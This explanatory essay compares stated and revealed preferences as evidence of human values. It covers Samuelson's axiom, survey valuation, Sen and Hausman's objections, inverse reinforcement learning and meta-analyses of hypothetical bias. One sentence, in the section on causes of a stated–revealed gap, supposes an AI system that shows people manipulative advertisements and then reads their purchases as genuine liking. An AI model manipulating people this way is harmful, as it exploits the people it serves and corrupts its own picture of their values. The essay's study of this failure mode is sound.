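# Stated and revealed preferences in human-written text as evidence of human values

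## Stated preferences, revealed preferences and written text

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people express in speech or writing, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Both are evidence of what people value, and economists have argued since the 1930s about how far to trust each. The argument now also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly on human writing.

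The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau is a well-known example of someone whose writing conflicted with his choices. In *Emile*, his 1762 treatise on education, he pleaded for more understanding towards children than was usual at the time, and warned that a father who neglects his duties to them will weep bitterly and find no consolation. Two years later, Voltaire told the public in a pamphlet, *Le Sentiment des citoyens*, that Rousseau had abandoned his own children. By his own account, Rousseau had five children with his partner, Thérèse Levasseur, and placed each of them in a foundling hospital at birth. *Nobody's Children?* (2012), a lecture on the foundlings of the Enlightenment, notes that he admitted this in the *Confessions* and in private letters, one of which dates from 1751, eleven years before *Emile*.

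Rousseau's remarks on fatherhood are a **stated preference**, which is what a person says or writes that they prefer or value when the answer has no consequences for them. Publishing the remarks did not oblige him to raise his children. Sending his five children to the foundling hospital is evidence of a **revealed preference**, which an observer infers from what a person chooses among the options they have. The **stated–revealed gap** is the difference between the preferences a person states and those their choices suggest. A **value** is a lasting aim or standard, such as honesty or security, by which a person judges options and conduct. It is more general than a preference for one option over another.

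A **value learner** is an AI system built to infer from evidence what people value and to act on the result. Suppose such a system had to advise Rousseau about a sixth child. It would conclude from *Emile* alone that he held a father's duties sacred, and from the hospital's admission books alone that he did not want the child at home. He may have been a hypocrite, or he may have written *Emile* out of remorse, since he had made his choices years before the book.

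### Samuelson's proposal

In the 1870s, William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and the other founders of modern demand theory explained purchases by utility, which they understood as a feeling of pleasure. Nobody could observe this feeling. In the 1930s, their successors kept the word but used it only for the order in which a person ranks baskets of goods, not for how much the person prefers one to another. In *The Road to Rationalization*, a history of the theory, Hands attributes these changes partly to a wish to bring it closer to what economists can observe.

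In a 1938 article in the journal *Economica*, Paul Samuelson pointed out that the reformers' criticism of the old theory also applied to their new one. If an economist cannot learn through introspection how much utility a person gets from a good, many people will doubt that the economist can learn that way the rate at which the person would swap one good for another, and the reformed theory depended on those rates. Samuelson proposed to base demand theory on observed choice instead.

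If a shopper buys basket x on a day when basket y would have cost the same or less, she reveals that she prefers x, because she could have bought y instead. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, write this as a condition on prices. If p is the day's list of prices and p·x is the total cost of x at those prices, a shopper who buys x directly reveals a preference for it over y whenever p·x ≥ p·y.

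A single purchase can never contradict this account, so testing the theory requires at least two. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that someone who has revealed a preference for x over y never reveals one for y over x. Suppose one basket holds three loaves and one coffee, and another holds one loaf and three coffees. In week one a loaf costs $2 and a coffee $1, so the baskets cost $7 and $5, and a shopper buys the one with more bread. In week two the prices are swapped, so the baskets cost $5 and $7, and she buys the one with more coffee. Both times she could have afforded the other basket, so no fixed ranking of the two fits both choices, and she has violated the axiom.

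Hendrik Houthakker extended the test in 1950 to longer chains, so that preferring x to y, y to z and z to x also counts as a failure. In 1967 Sydney Afriat adapted it to the data economists have, which is a finite list of purchases rather than everything a person would buy at every possible price. He proved that a well-behaved utility function can account for such a list if and only if the purchases satisfy a slightly relaxed form of Houthakker's condition. An economist can therefore infer a ranking from a shopper's receipts without asking the shopper anything.

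In a later article, from 1948, Samuelson wrote that "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", but added that there must be a consistent pattern to reveal. The method also needs a good deal of data, because the observer has to know what the person turned down as well as what they took. It ranks the person's preferences without giving the reasons for them, which limits what it can prove about anyone's values. Even within economics, the move to observed choice settled less than its advocates hoped. Hands finds that they never agreed on what the theory's empirical content was.

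### Surveys for goods without a market

People care about some things that are never sold. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, credit Howard Bowen in 1943 and Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup in 1947 with the first proposals to value such goods by opinion survey. Bowen was thinking of landscape beautification and Ciriacy-Wantrup of soil conservation. Individuals cannot buy their own share of either, so purchases don't show how much people value them. Bowen thought that voting was the closest substitute for a purchase, and that a poll could stand in for a vote if the sample was representative and the pollster worded the questions as a ballot would. Such surveys are still needed because, as Carson (2012) observes, voters in the United States rarely decide such questions in state or local ballots, and never in national ones.

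Samuelson himself soon gave a reason to doubt the proposal. In a 1954 paper on public goods, he wrote that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals," meaning that people will understate their interest in a shared good if they hope others will pay for it. Milton Friedman distrusted surveys for another reason. An expert pool player sinks the ball without knowing the physics of the shot, and Friedman argued that people may likewise behave just as economic theory predicts without being able to say how. Both problems, dishonesty and limited self-knowledge, apply to a diary or a forum post as much as to a questionnaire.

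For his 1963 Harvard dissertation on recreation in the Maine woods, Robert Davis interviewed visitors using what he called a bidding game. *Constructing Markets* (Banzhaf, 2016) describes how Davis asked each visitor whether they would still have come if the trip had cost a certain amount more. He then raised the amount in set steps after a yes, or lowered it after a no, until the answer changed. That point gave the visitor's willingness to pay, the most a person could give up for something and be no worse off than without it. Davis used the answers to construct a demand curve for days in the woods. He and Jack Knetsch later compared the result with an estimate based on how far people actually travelled, which is a revealed-preference method, and the two were similar.

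Economists could make that comparison because they can observe what visitors to Maine do. In 1967 John Krutilla drew attention to existence value, the worth that people attach to a wilderness simply because it exists. Someone who cares about the Alaskan coast may never visit it, which leaves no trip or purchase to study, so surveys became the only way to measure this value. The method is called contingent valuation because the answers are contingent on the imaginary market that the survey describes.

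The method came under attack when large sums began to depend on it. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled at least 11 million gallons of oil on a stretch of Alaska that few people used for recreation and many regarded as pristine, so existence value was bound to be a large part of any claim. According to Banzhaf, a survey for the public trustees put losses of this kind as high as $2.8 billion, and Exxon spent heavily on research into the flaws of such surveys. Critics could already cite a finding by Daniel Kahneman and Knetsch from the 1980s that people said they would pay about as much to stock one lake with fish as to stock all the lakes in Ontario. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the answers measure the value of fish in a particular lake.

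The US government's ocean agency, NOAA, had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, so it asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge contingent valuation surveys. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that these surveys can estimate a resource's value, even to people who never use it, reliably enough for a court or an agency to start from. Academic economists remained divided over the method.

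Carson and Hanemann prefer to treat the two kinds of evidence as complements. Choices really happened, but an economist needs many assumptions to infer the value of a clean river from them. A survey can ask about the river directly, but the payment is hypothetical, and experimenters have since measured how much difference that makes. A good survey of this type also carefully controls the conditions under which people state their preferences. Before answering, respondents learn what the current situation is, what would change, who would make the change and how they would pay. Hardly anything people write of their own accord meets those conditions.

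### Schwartz's ten values

Willingness to pay suits forests and fish better than it suits loyalty or independence. For values in the broader sense many researchers use an inventory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and several studies of text count words under its headings. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, belongs to a tradition that regards values as the criteria people use to evaluate actions, people and events. The theory has ten of them, in four groups:

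- Openness to change: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) and hedonism (pleasure), which also borders on the next group.
- Self-enhancement: achievement (success by social standards) and power (status, and control over people and resources).
- Conservation: security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint from acts that would upset others or break norms) and tradition (respect for inherited customs and beliefs).
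- Self-transcendence: benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature).

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere feel a pull between openness to change and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. This is one reason to expect people's writing to differ from their conduct. A writer can praise ambition and devotion to family on the same page without giving up either, but has to choose between the office and the children when only one evening is free.

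Findings from 82 countries support this standard scheme of human values. Most of these findings come from two questionnaires, in which people rate how important each value is to them or how closely they resemble a person described in a few lines. The scheme therefore largely describes what people say about themselves.

### What a language model learns from

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. In **pretraining**, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from web pages, along with books, articles and computer code. They gradually adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The model picks up grammar, facts, and the opinions and manners of many writers, because all of these help it predict the text. **Post-training** then shapes the model's behavior.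 Developers may show it examples of good answers, reward it for the kind of answer human raters prefer, or train it to follow written principles.

Web text consists largely of what people decided to tell other people, such as opinions, advice, reviews, arguments and advertisements. Most direct records of choices are held privately by organizations such as banks, hospitals and phone companies, which do not usually publish their customers' card payments, patients' medical files or users' location histories. Legislators' recorded votes and Wikipedia's edit histories are exceptions. More often, a choice appears in text because someone described it, and people seldom list all the alternatives they had, which Samuelson's method requires.

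Rousseau's treatment of his children became public through an enemy's pamphlet and his own confessions. A model trained on all these writings would learn about his conduct as well as his advice on raising children, but only through statements by people who had their own reasons for making them. Post-training adds evidence a little closer to real choice, since a rater picks the better of two answers. But both options are pieces of text, and the rater has little to gain or lose by the pick.

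Measuring how far text misstates what people value does not settle whether a value learner should correct the text towards people's conduct where the two disagree. For example, someone could accept that *Emile* is a poor guide to how Rousseau treated his children and still want a machine to learn about the care of children from it.

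## What a choice or a statement can prove about a person's values

Under Samuelson's weak axiom, a shopper who has revealed a preference for basket x over basket y cannot later reveal a preference for y over x. So if she later buys y at prices q, x must cost more than y at those prices (q·x > q·y).

The shopper who switched from bread to coffee when their prices swapped fails this test, because she could still have afforded her first basket. Suppose instead that in week two a loaf had risen from $2 to $3 and a coffee had stayed at $1. Her first basket, three loaves and one coffee, would then have cost $10, and the second, one loaf and three coffees, $6. If she bought the second basket, she would pass the test, because the first would have cost more than she spent. She may like the first basket as much as ever and have switched only because of the price.

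### Sen's objections

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought that economists expected too much of a single ranking of a person's preferences. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he questioned whether "one preference ordering" could reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done and also describe what they actually do.

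*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture makes you better off. If you feel no worse but think the torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. Two people could give the same amount to a campaign against torture, one out of sympathy and the other out of commitment. Their donations are good evidence that both oppose torture, but poor evidence of what would make either of them happier.

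Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, later argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss two of his examples. In one, a dinner guest takes no apple when only one is left in the basket, but takes one when there are two. She violates the weak axiom by choosing no apple over an apple and then doing the reverse, though she was only avoiding taking the last one. In the other, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home when the offer is tea or cocaine, because the extra option has changed what she believes about the host.

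Bossert and Suzumura propose a way to handle cases like the guest who leaves the last apple. The observer first lists which options a norm forbids on each menu, then requires only that the person's choice be at least as good as the options still permitted. If the norm forbids taking the last apple, the guest's behavior fits a ranking that puts having an apple above having nothing. The observer must learn the norm from a source other than the choices themselves, because an observer free to invent norms could declare every rejected option forbidden, and any behavior would pass. Text has an advantage over records of choice here, since people write a good deal about manners, even though they rarely explain individual choices like leaving an apple.

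### Hausman on belief

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concluded that economists should give up revealed preference altogether. Hausman's best-known argument is that a choice shows a preference only given what the chooser believes. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates this with Sam, who eats a full spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will wrongly expect her to choose it again. With enough freedom to assign beliefs, an observer can reconcile any choice with any preference. In consumer theory, economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that shoppers know what they are buying.

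Some economists and philosophers reply that "preference" in economics is only shorthand for a pattern in choices, so the observer has no hidden state to get wrong. Beck answers that such shorthand cannot explain anything, because "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" would mean that she chose it because she chose it. He adds that predictions about new situations may still go wrong without the right beliefs. This matters for a value learner, which has to act in situations the person has never faced. *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* goes further than Hausman, arguing that choices would not reveal preferences even to someone who knew the chooser's beliefs.

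The same difficulty arises with values. A father who refuses a vaccine for his daughter may care about her health as much as one who accepts it. His refusal alone could suggest indifference, but if he also said what he thinks the vaccine does, we would know the belief behind it.

### One behavior, opposite rewards

In AI research, inverse reinforcement learning means inferring goals from behavior. Researchers represent the goals as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could infer about R given what a person would do in every possible situation, but no assumptions about how rational the person is.

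A policy, π, is a person's complete pattern of behavior. A planner, p, turns the person's reward function, R, into behavior, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. To infer the person's values, a machine has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π. But for any reward function, there is a planner that fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless.

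Take a woman who gives a tenth of her salary to charity every month. At least three kinds of account fit everything she does:

- She is rational and her reward function is R, which scores giving highly.
- She is anti-rational and her reward function is −R. She hates giving, and reliably picks whatever she likes least.
- She is indifferent. Her reward is zero everywhere, and she carries out this behavior as a clockwork toy would.

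The second account fits her behavior because two minus signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Watching her for longer cannot help the machine, because it already knows her whole policy. Building on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever the machine does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with her behavior.

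Preferring the simplest account, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, does not single out the right account of a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. Any program for a planner and a reward becomes a program for the policy once a short step is added that applies the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for the indifferent woman needs only her policy and a reward of zero, so it is about as short as any can be. Her anti-rational double adds only two minus signs to whatever account one started with. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

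A sensible account probably needs a longer program, because it has to record where and by how much the person goes wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. A sensible account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible account needs a longer program is a conjecture, though, and critics have challenged it. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the sensible account might be the shortest program that produces their behavior. Even then, the version with both signs reversed would be only a few symbols longer, so simplicity would favor the right answer only slightly.

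Critics also point out that the same trick works on theories in physics, where nobody worries about it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that an engineer can use either of two physical theories that make identical predictions, but two reward functions that predict the same behavior can give a machine opposite instructions once it acts to satisfy them. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related point about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's advice to treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict it. A value learner has to identify the desires in order to satisfy them, and it can predict behavior well without having identified them.

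Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Another approach is to examine the reasoning behind a choice. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only two particular cards could beat, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her call fits either goal, even though the two are opposites in this hand. Someone who could see that she relied on the odds would know that she wanted the money, provided they could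 tell which part of her reasoning represented the odds.

Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that the result still applies when the machine has everything people have written. The machine can treat text as more behavior, so writing alone does not supply the missing assumptions. One of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior and all those books is that the person is always rational and the books are "speech acts" that nobody should take literally, like a dishonest politician's promises. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the machine can then read psychology papers and novels as information about what people want. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and he notes that anchoring is formally very close to a taste.

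Today's language models can explain that anchoring is a bias and a liking for chocolate is not. This supports the optimistic scenario, but the models learned the distinction from writers who already shared the assumption, and a model that explains the distinction well may still misapply it in a case nobody has labelled.

### Modelling noisy choices and flattering statements

In practice researchers do assume something about rationality, and usually they assume that people choose well but with some noise. The standard model gives the probability of choosing option a as

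P(a) ∝ exp(β·U(a))

Here U(a) is the option's utility to the person, and β is how reliably they pick the better option. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. A person with β = 0 chooses at random.

The formula gives the same probabilities if β and U both change sign, so requiring β to be positive is a normative assumption, though few people would dispute it. Doubling U and halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. This ambiguity is harder to resolve, because choices alone do not show whether a person has a strong preference or chooses carefully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the general problem as ill-posed, because many settings of a model's parameters can produce the same behavior. Researchers have nonetheless used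 these methods successfully to predict how cars will move.

Predicting which car someone will choose is easier than finding out what a smoker values. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and a model that allows only for random errors goes wrong when someone repeats the same mistake. Under such a model, a man who intends to quit but buys cigarettes every morning appears to like smoking very much.

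A statement is also a choice, made among the things a person could say. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, model it with the same kind of formula. Their speaker, Ann, has to tell Bob what she thought of his poem. She chooses the words w with probability proportional to exp(α·U(w)), where α plays the part of β and

U(w) = ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pres·U_pres − C(w)

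U_inf measures how well Bob could work out Ann's real opinion from her words, and U_soc measures how good her words make the poem seem. U_pres measures how good Ann looks, that is, how strongly Bob would conclude from her words that she has the motives she wants him to see, such as being both honest and kind. C(w) is the effort of a longer phrase, and each ω is the weight Ann gives to the corresponding goal.

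To test the model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say about work that deserved between zero and three hearts. They told participants that she wanted to be informative, kind or both, and offered eight phrases, from "It was terrible" to "It wasn't amazing". When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about something bad, participants tended to choose phrases like "It wasn't terrible". The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in answers, compared with 92% without the term for looking good and 83% with information alone. Even when Ann's stated goal was to be informative, the best-fitting weights were 0.62 for looking good and 0.36 for informing Bob.

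These weights come from a small menu of phrases about poems and the like, and participants were guessing what somebody else would say. They shouldn't be carried over to what people write about their own values. The structure can be, however. If v is the value a speaker actually holds, and kindness to the listener is not at stake, the model becomes

P(w | v) ∝ exp(α·[ω_inf·U_inf(w, v) + ω_pres·U_pres(w) − C(w)])

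Only the first term depends on v. As the weight on looking good rises relative to the weight on informing, people who hold the value and people who lack it say much the same thing, so their words become poor evidence of which group they belong to. **Self-presentation** is psychologists' term for choosing what to say or show to shape how others see you. **Social desirability bias** is the tendency to give survey answers that look good by prevailing norms.

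### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks a colleague is equally likely to care or not care about charity, and then sees one piece of evidence. With an even prior, Bayes' rule says the new probability that the colleague cares is the probability of the evidence if they care, divided by the sum of its probability if they care and its probability if they don't. The figures below are invented.

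| Evidence | Probability if they care | Probability if they don't | Probability that they care, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says so in private | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Says so in public | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Gives in private | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Gives in front of colleagues | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

For the private statement, the calculation is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 0.75. The result depends on the ratio between the two middle columns. Both people who care and people who don't are more likely to say they care in public than in private, but the increase is much larger for people who don't, so the public statement barely changes the observer's estimate. The gift in front of colleagues is nearly as uninformative, even though it costs money. In this example, the audience matters more than whether the evidence is a statement or an action.

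Not giving in private is only weak evidence that someone doesn't care, because most people who care don't give in private either. It lowers the probability that they care to 0.40, whereas not saying in private that they care lowers it to 0.125. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the person cares, the probability is 0.67 for a colleague who says in private that they care but gives nothing. A learner that used only choices would conclude from the missing gift that the colleague probably doesn't care.

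It is tempting to think that a large enough body of text would overcome weak evidence of this kind. Random errors do shrink as text accumulates, but an error that all the writers share stays the same size. If every writer's statement is off by the same average amount b, and the random part has variance σ², the expected squared error of an average over n independent writers is

b² + σ²/n

More text shrinks only the second term. Suppose that 40% of people care about charity. Under the invented figures for public statements, 95% of them say they care, and so do 85% of everyone else, so the share who say they care is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.89. A learner that treats these statements as true overestimates the share who care by 49 percentage points. The standard error of its estimate is about three percentage points with a hundred writers and about 0.03 with a million, so more text makes the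 learner far more confident in the same wrong estimate.

A learner that knew the figures 0.95 and 0.85 could correct the error, since (0.89 − 0.85) / (0.95 − 0.85) = 0.4. But the result is sensitive to small mistakes in those figures. If the learner believed that 80% rather than 85% of those who don't care claim to, it would get 0.6. The right figure can't be determined by counting public statements, because both sets of figures predict the same 89%. The learner needs other evidence, such as private records or experiments that vary the audience.

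Repeated statements by one person have a similar weakness. Someone who claims a value once to impress colleagues will probably claim it ten times for the same reason, so the later statements add very little evidence. Treating ten public statements as independent would overstate the evidence, raising the probability that the person holds the value from 0.5 to 0.75.

### Five causes of a stated–revealed gap

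When people's words and conduct disagree, which of the two to trust depends on why they disagree. There are at least five possible causes.

The first is misreporting to others. A man tells his colleagues that he cares about charity, knowing that he doesn't, because he wants them to think well of him. His choices are better evidence of his values than what he tells his colleagues, as long as he makes them when no one is watching. A private remark to a friend may be almost as good.

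Self-deception is harder to detect, because the man believes what he says and would write the same thing in a private diary, so privacy doesn't help much. His choices are again better evidence of what motivates him. If he gives rarely, and only when people are watching, the simpler explanation is that he wants others, and himself, to believe that he cares. Defending his claim would take a separate excuse for each occasion. His statement is still good evidence of the kind of person he would like to be.

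People also mispredict their own behavior even when they aren't trying to impress anyone. Someone may sincerely say she would give away half of a lottery win, then win and find that she has other plans for the money. Her actual choice is better evidence of how she weighs the gift against those plans, because when she made the prediction she could only imagine having the money.

When a person has weak will, what they say is usually better evidence of their values than what they choose. Weakness of will is often modeled as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward worth A now is worth A / (1 + kD) if it is D days away, where k measures impatience. For example, a person with k = 1 might have to choose between 60 units on one day and 100 the day after. Ten days before the first day, the options are worth 60/11 ≈ 5.5 and 100/12 ≈ 8.3, so the person plans to wait. When the first day arrives, the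 options are worth 60 and 50, and the person takes the 60. An observer who sees only this choice will conclude that the person prefers the smaller reward. Such cases are probably common, since *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that researchers think hyperbolic discounting fits people better than exponential discounting does. If someone gives something up to make a plan binding, for instance by locking savings away, that plan is better evidence than one they only announce.

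The last cause is a lack of means or options. A tenant who lives beside a motorway may value quiet as much as anyone but be unable to afford it. Her choice shows only which flat she prefers among those within her budget, so what she says about noise is better evidence. Someone else can also control the options. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy, and naively concludes that they really like the product. A value learner with that much influence over people's choices would partly be observing its own effects.

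Some researchers hope to learn from the disagreement between what people say and what they do. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested training a system on both what people do and what they approve of. The same preferences underlie both, so any difference should come from bias. Martin observes that people discount the future less in what they say than in what they do, which makes the method promising for weakness of will. But when people misreport their views, the distortion is in the stated approval, so the system would still have to know which cause produced the difference. If a colleague praises charity and gives nothing, it would help to know whether he has any money to spare, what he says at home, and whether he would sign up today for a donation that starts next year.

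## Experiments comparing hypothetical with paid choices

Much differs between praising charity in conversation and standing in front of a collection box, but experimenters can hold most of it constant. In the standard design, they offer the same good, described in the same words, to two groups formed at random. One group says what it would pay, and the other pays and takes the good home. If the groups' averages differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is that only one group's money was real. Economists call this difference **hypothetical bias**, and usually express it as a ratio:

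average amount stated / average amount paid

A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 1.5 means that people overstated what they would pay by 50%.

The paying group needs a reason to be honest, because buyers who hope for a bargain will name a low price. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe a common solution, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. The participant names the most they would pay, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named amount, the participant must buy at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. If a mug is worth $6 to a participant, she does best by naming $6. If she names $8 and the draw is $7, she has to pay $1 more than the mug is worth to her. If she names $4 and the draw is $5, she misses the chance to buy it for $1 less than it is worth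 to her.

### Yogurt with and without payment

Fang and colleagues (2021) compared hypothetical with paid choices of strawberry yogurt. Each participant chose four times, at different prices, between an ordinary yogurt, a light one and neither. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to five groups. Two groups chose from nutrition labels and two in a virtual-reality supermarket. In each pair, one group only imagined buying, while the other had to pay for any yogurt it chose. The fifth group saw photos and only imagined buying.

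Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, re-analysed the data and found that people were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a yogurt when the purchase was imaginary. The standard error was 4 points, so the data are compatible with an effect of about 10 to 26 points. The comparison is imperfectly matched because the photo group had no paying counterpart. Self-presentation is an unlikely explanation, since few people would choose yogurt to impress an experimenter. More probably, people are poor at predicting what they will do when they have to pay.

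Results have differed for other goods. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) reports that people in early experiments consistently overstated what they would pay for hunting permits, but that answers about pints of strawberries agreed with actual purchases.

### How large the bias is

Economists have pooled such experiments in several meta-analyses. In 2001 List and Gallet combined 29 studies and concluded that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about three. Murphy and colleagues used stricter criteria, requiring amounts in money and the same method of asking in both the hypothetical and the paid condition, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The ratio of hypothetical to paid amounts averaged 2.60, but the median was only 1.35.

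Later teams had more studies to work with. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) used 131 studies, selected from more than 500 published and unpublished articles. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) used 87 and found a median hypothetical bias of 1.41. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer goods.

| Meta-analysis | Goods | Sample | Average ratio |
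|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | Public and private | 29 studies, 58 comparisons | About 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | Public and private | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | 2.60 |
| Penn and Hu | Public and private | 131 studies, 908 comparisons | Almost 2 |
| Atozou and colleagues | Public and private | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | 2.11 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | Consumer goods | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | 1.21 |

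The averages are much higher than the medians because a few studies found very large bias. In the data of Murphy and colleagues, the ratios range from 0.76 to 25.08. Without the largest ratio, the average would fall from 2.60 to about 2.33, while the median would hardly change.

A simple average of ratios is also biased upward. If people in one study state half of what they pay, the ratio is 0.5, and if people in another state double, it is 2. The two errors are proportionally equal, but the ratios average 1.25, as if people tended to overstate. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this, because the logarithms of 0.5 and 2 cancel out. Schmidt and Bijmolt used logarithms, which is probably one reason their figure is so low. The averaging method also made a large difference in another review, *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (2019), in which Kanya and colleagues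 report that stated amounts were 3.2 times actual ones on a simple average of the studies, but 1.79 times when they pooled the results statistically.

The median is the better guide for predicting the result of a new survey, and it suggests an overstatement of 35% to 40%. But it describes the typical comparison between groups, not the typical person. A few respondents who name huge sums can produce a ratio of 1.4 even if everyone else answers accurately.

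The bias also seems to grow with the amount of money. Murphy and colleagues predict a ratio of about 1 when people state $10, 1.5 when they state $21.50 and 2 when they state $32.50. The direction is more reliable than the figures, since the simplest equation in the same paper gives a ratio of 1.84 for a stated value of only $7.18. Part of the pattern may also arise simply because inflating an answer makes it larger. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias for expensive products as well. They had predicted this because a person's budget limits real payments but not hypothetical ones.

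The meta-analyses often contradict each other on questions of method. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when respondents chose among options than when they named a price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring people's valuations from their choices among products gave about 10 percentage points more bias than asking them directly. The two teams also disagree about whether giving the same people both the hypothetical and the paid question reduces or increases the bias. Murphy and colleagues think such conflicts will persist until there is a full theory of why the bias occurs.

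Even the paid choices are an imperfect standard. Wuyang Hu, one of the two economists behind the 131-study analysis, points out in an interview (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*) that people in the paying group are still in an experiment and sometimes know someone is observing them. If they spend more freely than they would in a shop, the true bias is larger than the measured one.

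### Public and private goods

A value learner would need to know how people value public goods, such as clean air and wild rivers, as well as private goods, such as yogurt. Studies disagree about whether people overstate the value of public goods more. There are good reasons to expect that they do, since few people have ever paid for a public good separately and supporting one makes a good impression. List and Gallet found more bias for public goods, as did Penn and Hu, but Murphy and colleagues found only weak evidence of a difference, and Foster and Burrows (2017) found more bias for private goods. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the median ratios are almost identical, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public goods. The extremes differ slightly more, with 90% of the ratios below 3.69 for private goods and below 4.02 for public goods.

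Part of the confusion comes from what counts as a real payment. Experimenters can sell someone a yogurt, but for a public good they often have to ask for a donation. Samuelson warned that people may give less than a good is worth to them if they hope others will pay. Someone who values a wetland at $30 might say $30 but donate $10. The ratio of stated to paid value would then be 3, even though the statement was accurate and the donation understated the value.

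In 1996, Carson and colleagues compared surveys about public goods with estimates from behavior other than donating, such as how far people travel to a lake. On average, the stated values were 11% below the values inferred from behavior, according to an appendix to *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. The inferred values depend on economists' assumptions, so they are a weaker benchmark than cash payments. The comparison still suggests that the large ratios for public goods partly reflect people's reluctance to donate.

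### Correcting the answers

The simplest remedy is to warn respondents, before they answer, that people often claim in surveys that they would spend more than they really would, and to ask them not to. Economists call this "cheap talk". Crane reports that it reduced the bias by 41% in Penn and Hu's analysis. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) found that warnings work better for public goods, and better still if the researcher also reminds people of their budget and of other things they could buy. Warnings also work better where the bias is large, so some experimenters who thought them useless may have had little bias to remove.

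A second method is to ask people who say yes how certain they are, and to discount the doubtful answers, for instance by counting them as no. Penn and Hu estimate that this reduces hypothetical bias by 99%. However, the researcher has to decide how certain is certain enough, and a cut-off that makes answers match payments for one good may not work for another. A correct average can also hide mistakes about individuals. If ten doubtful people would have paid and ten confident ones would not, the total is right but twenty people are misclassified. Such errors would matter to a system that advises those people, though they may not matter to a government valuing a park.

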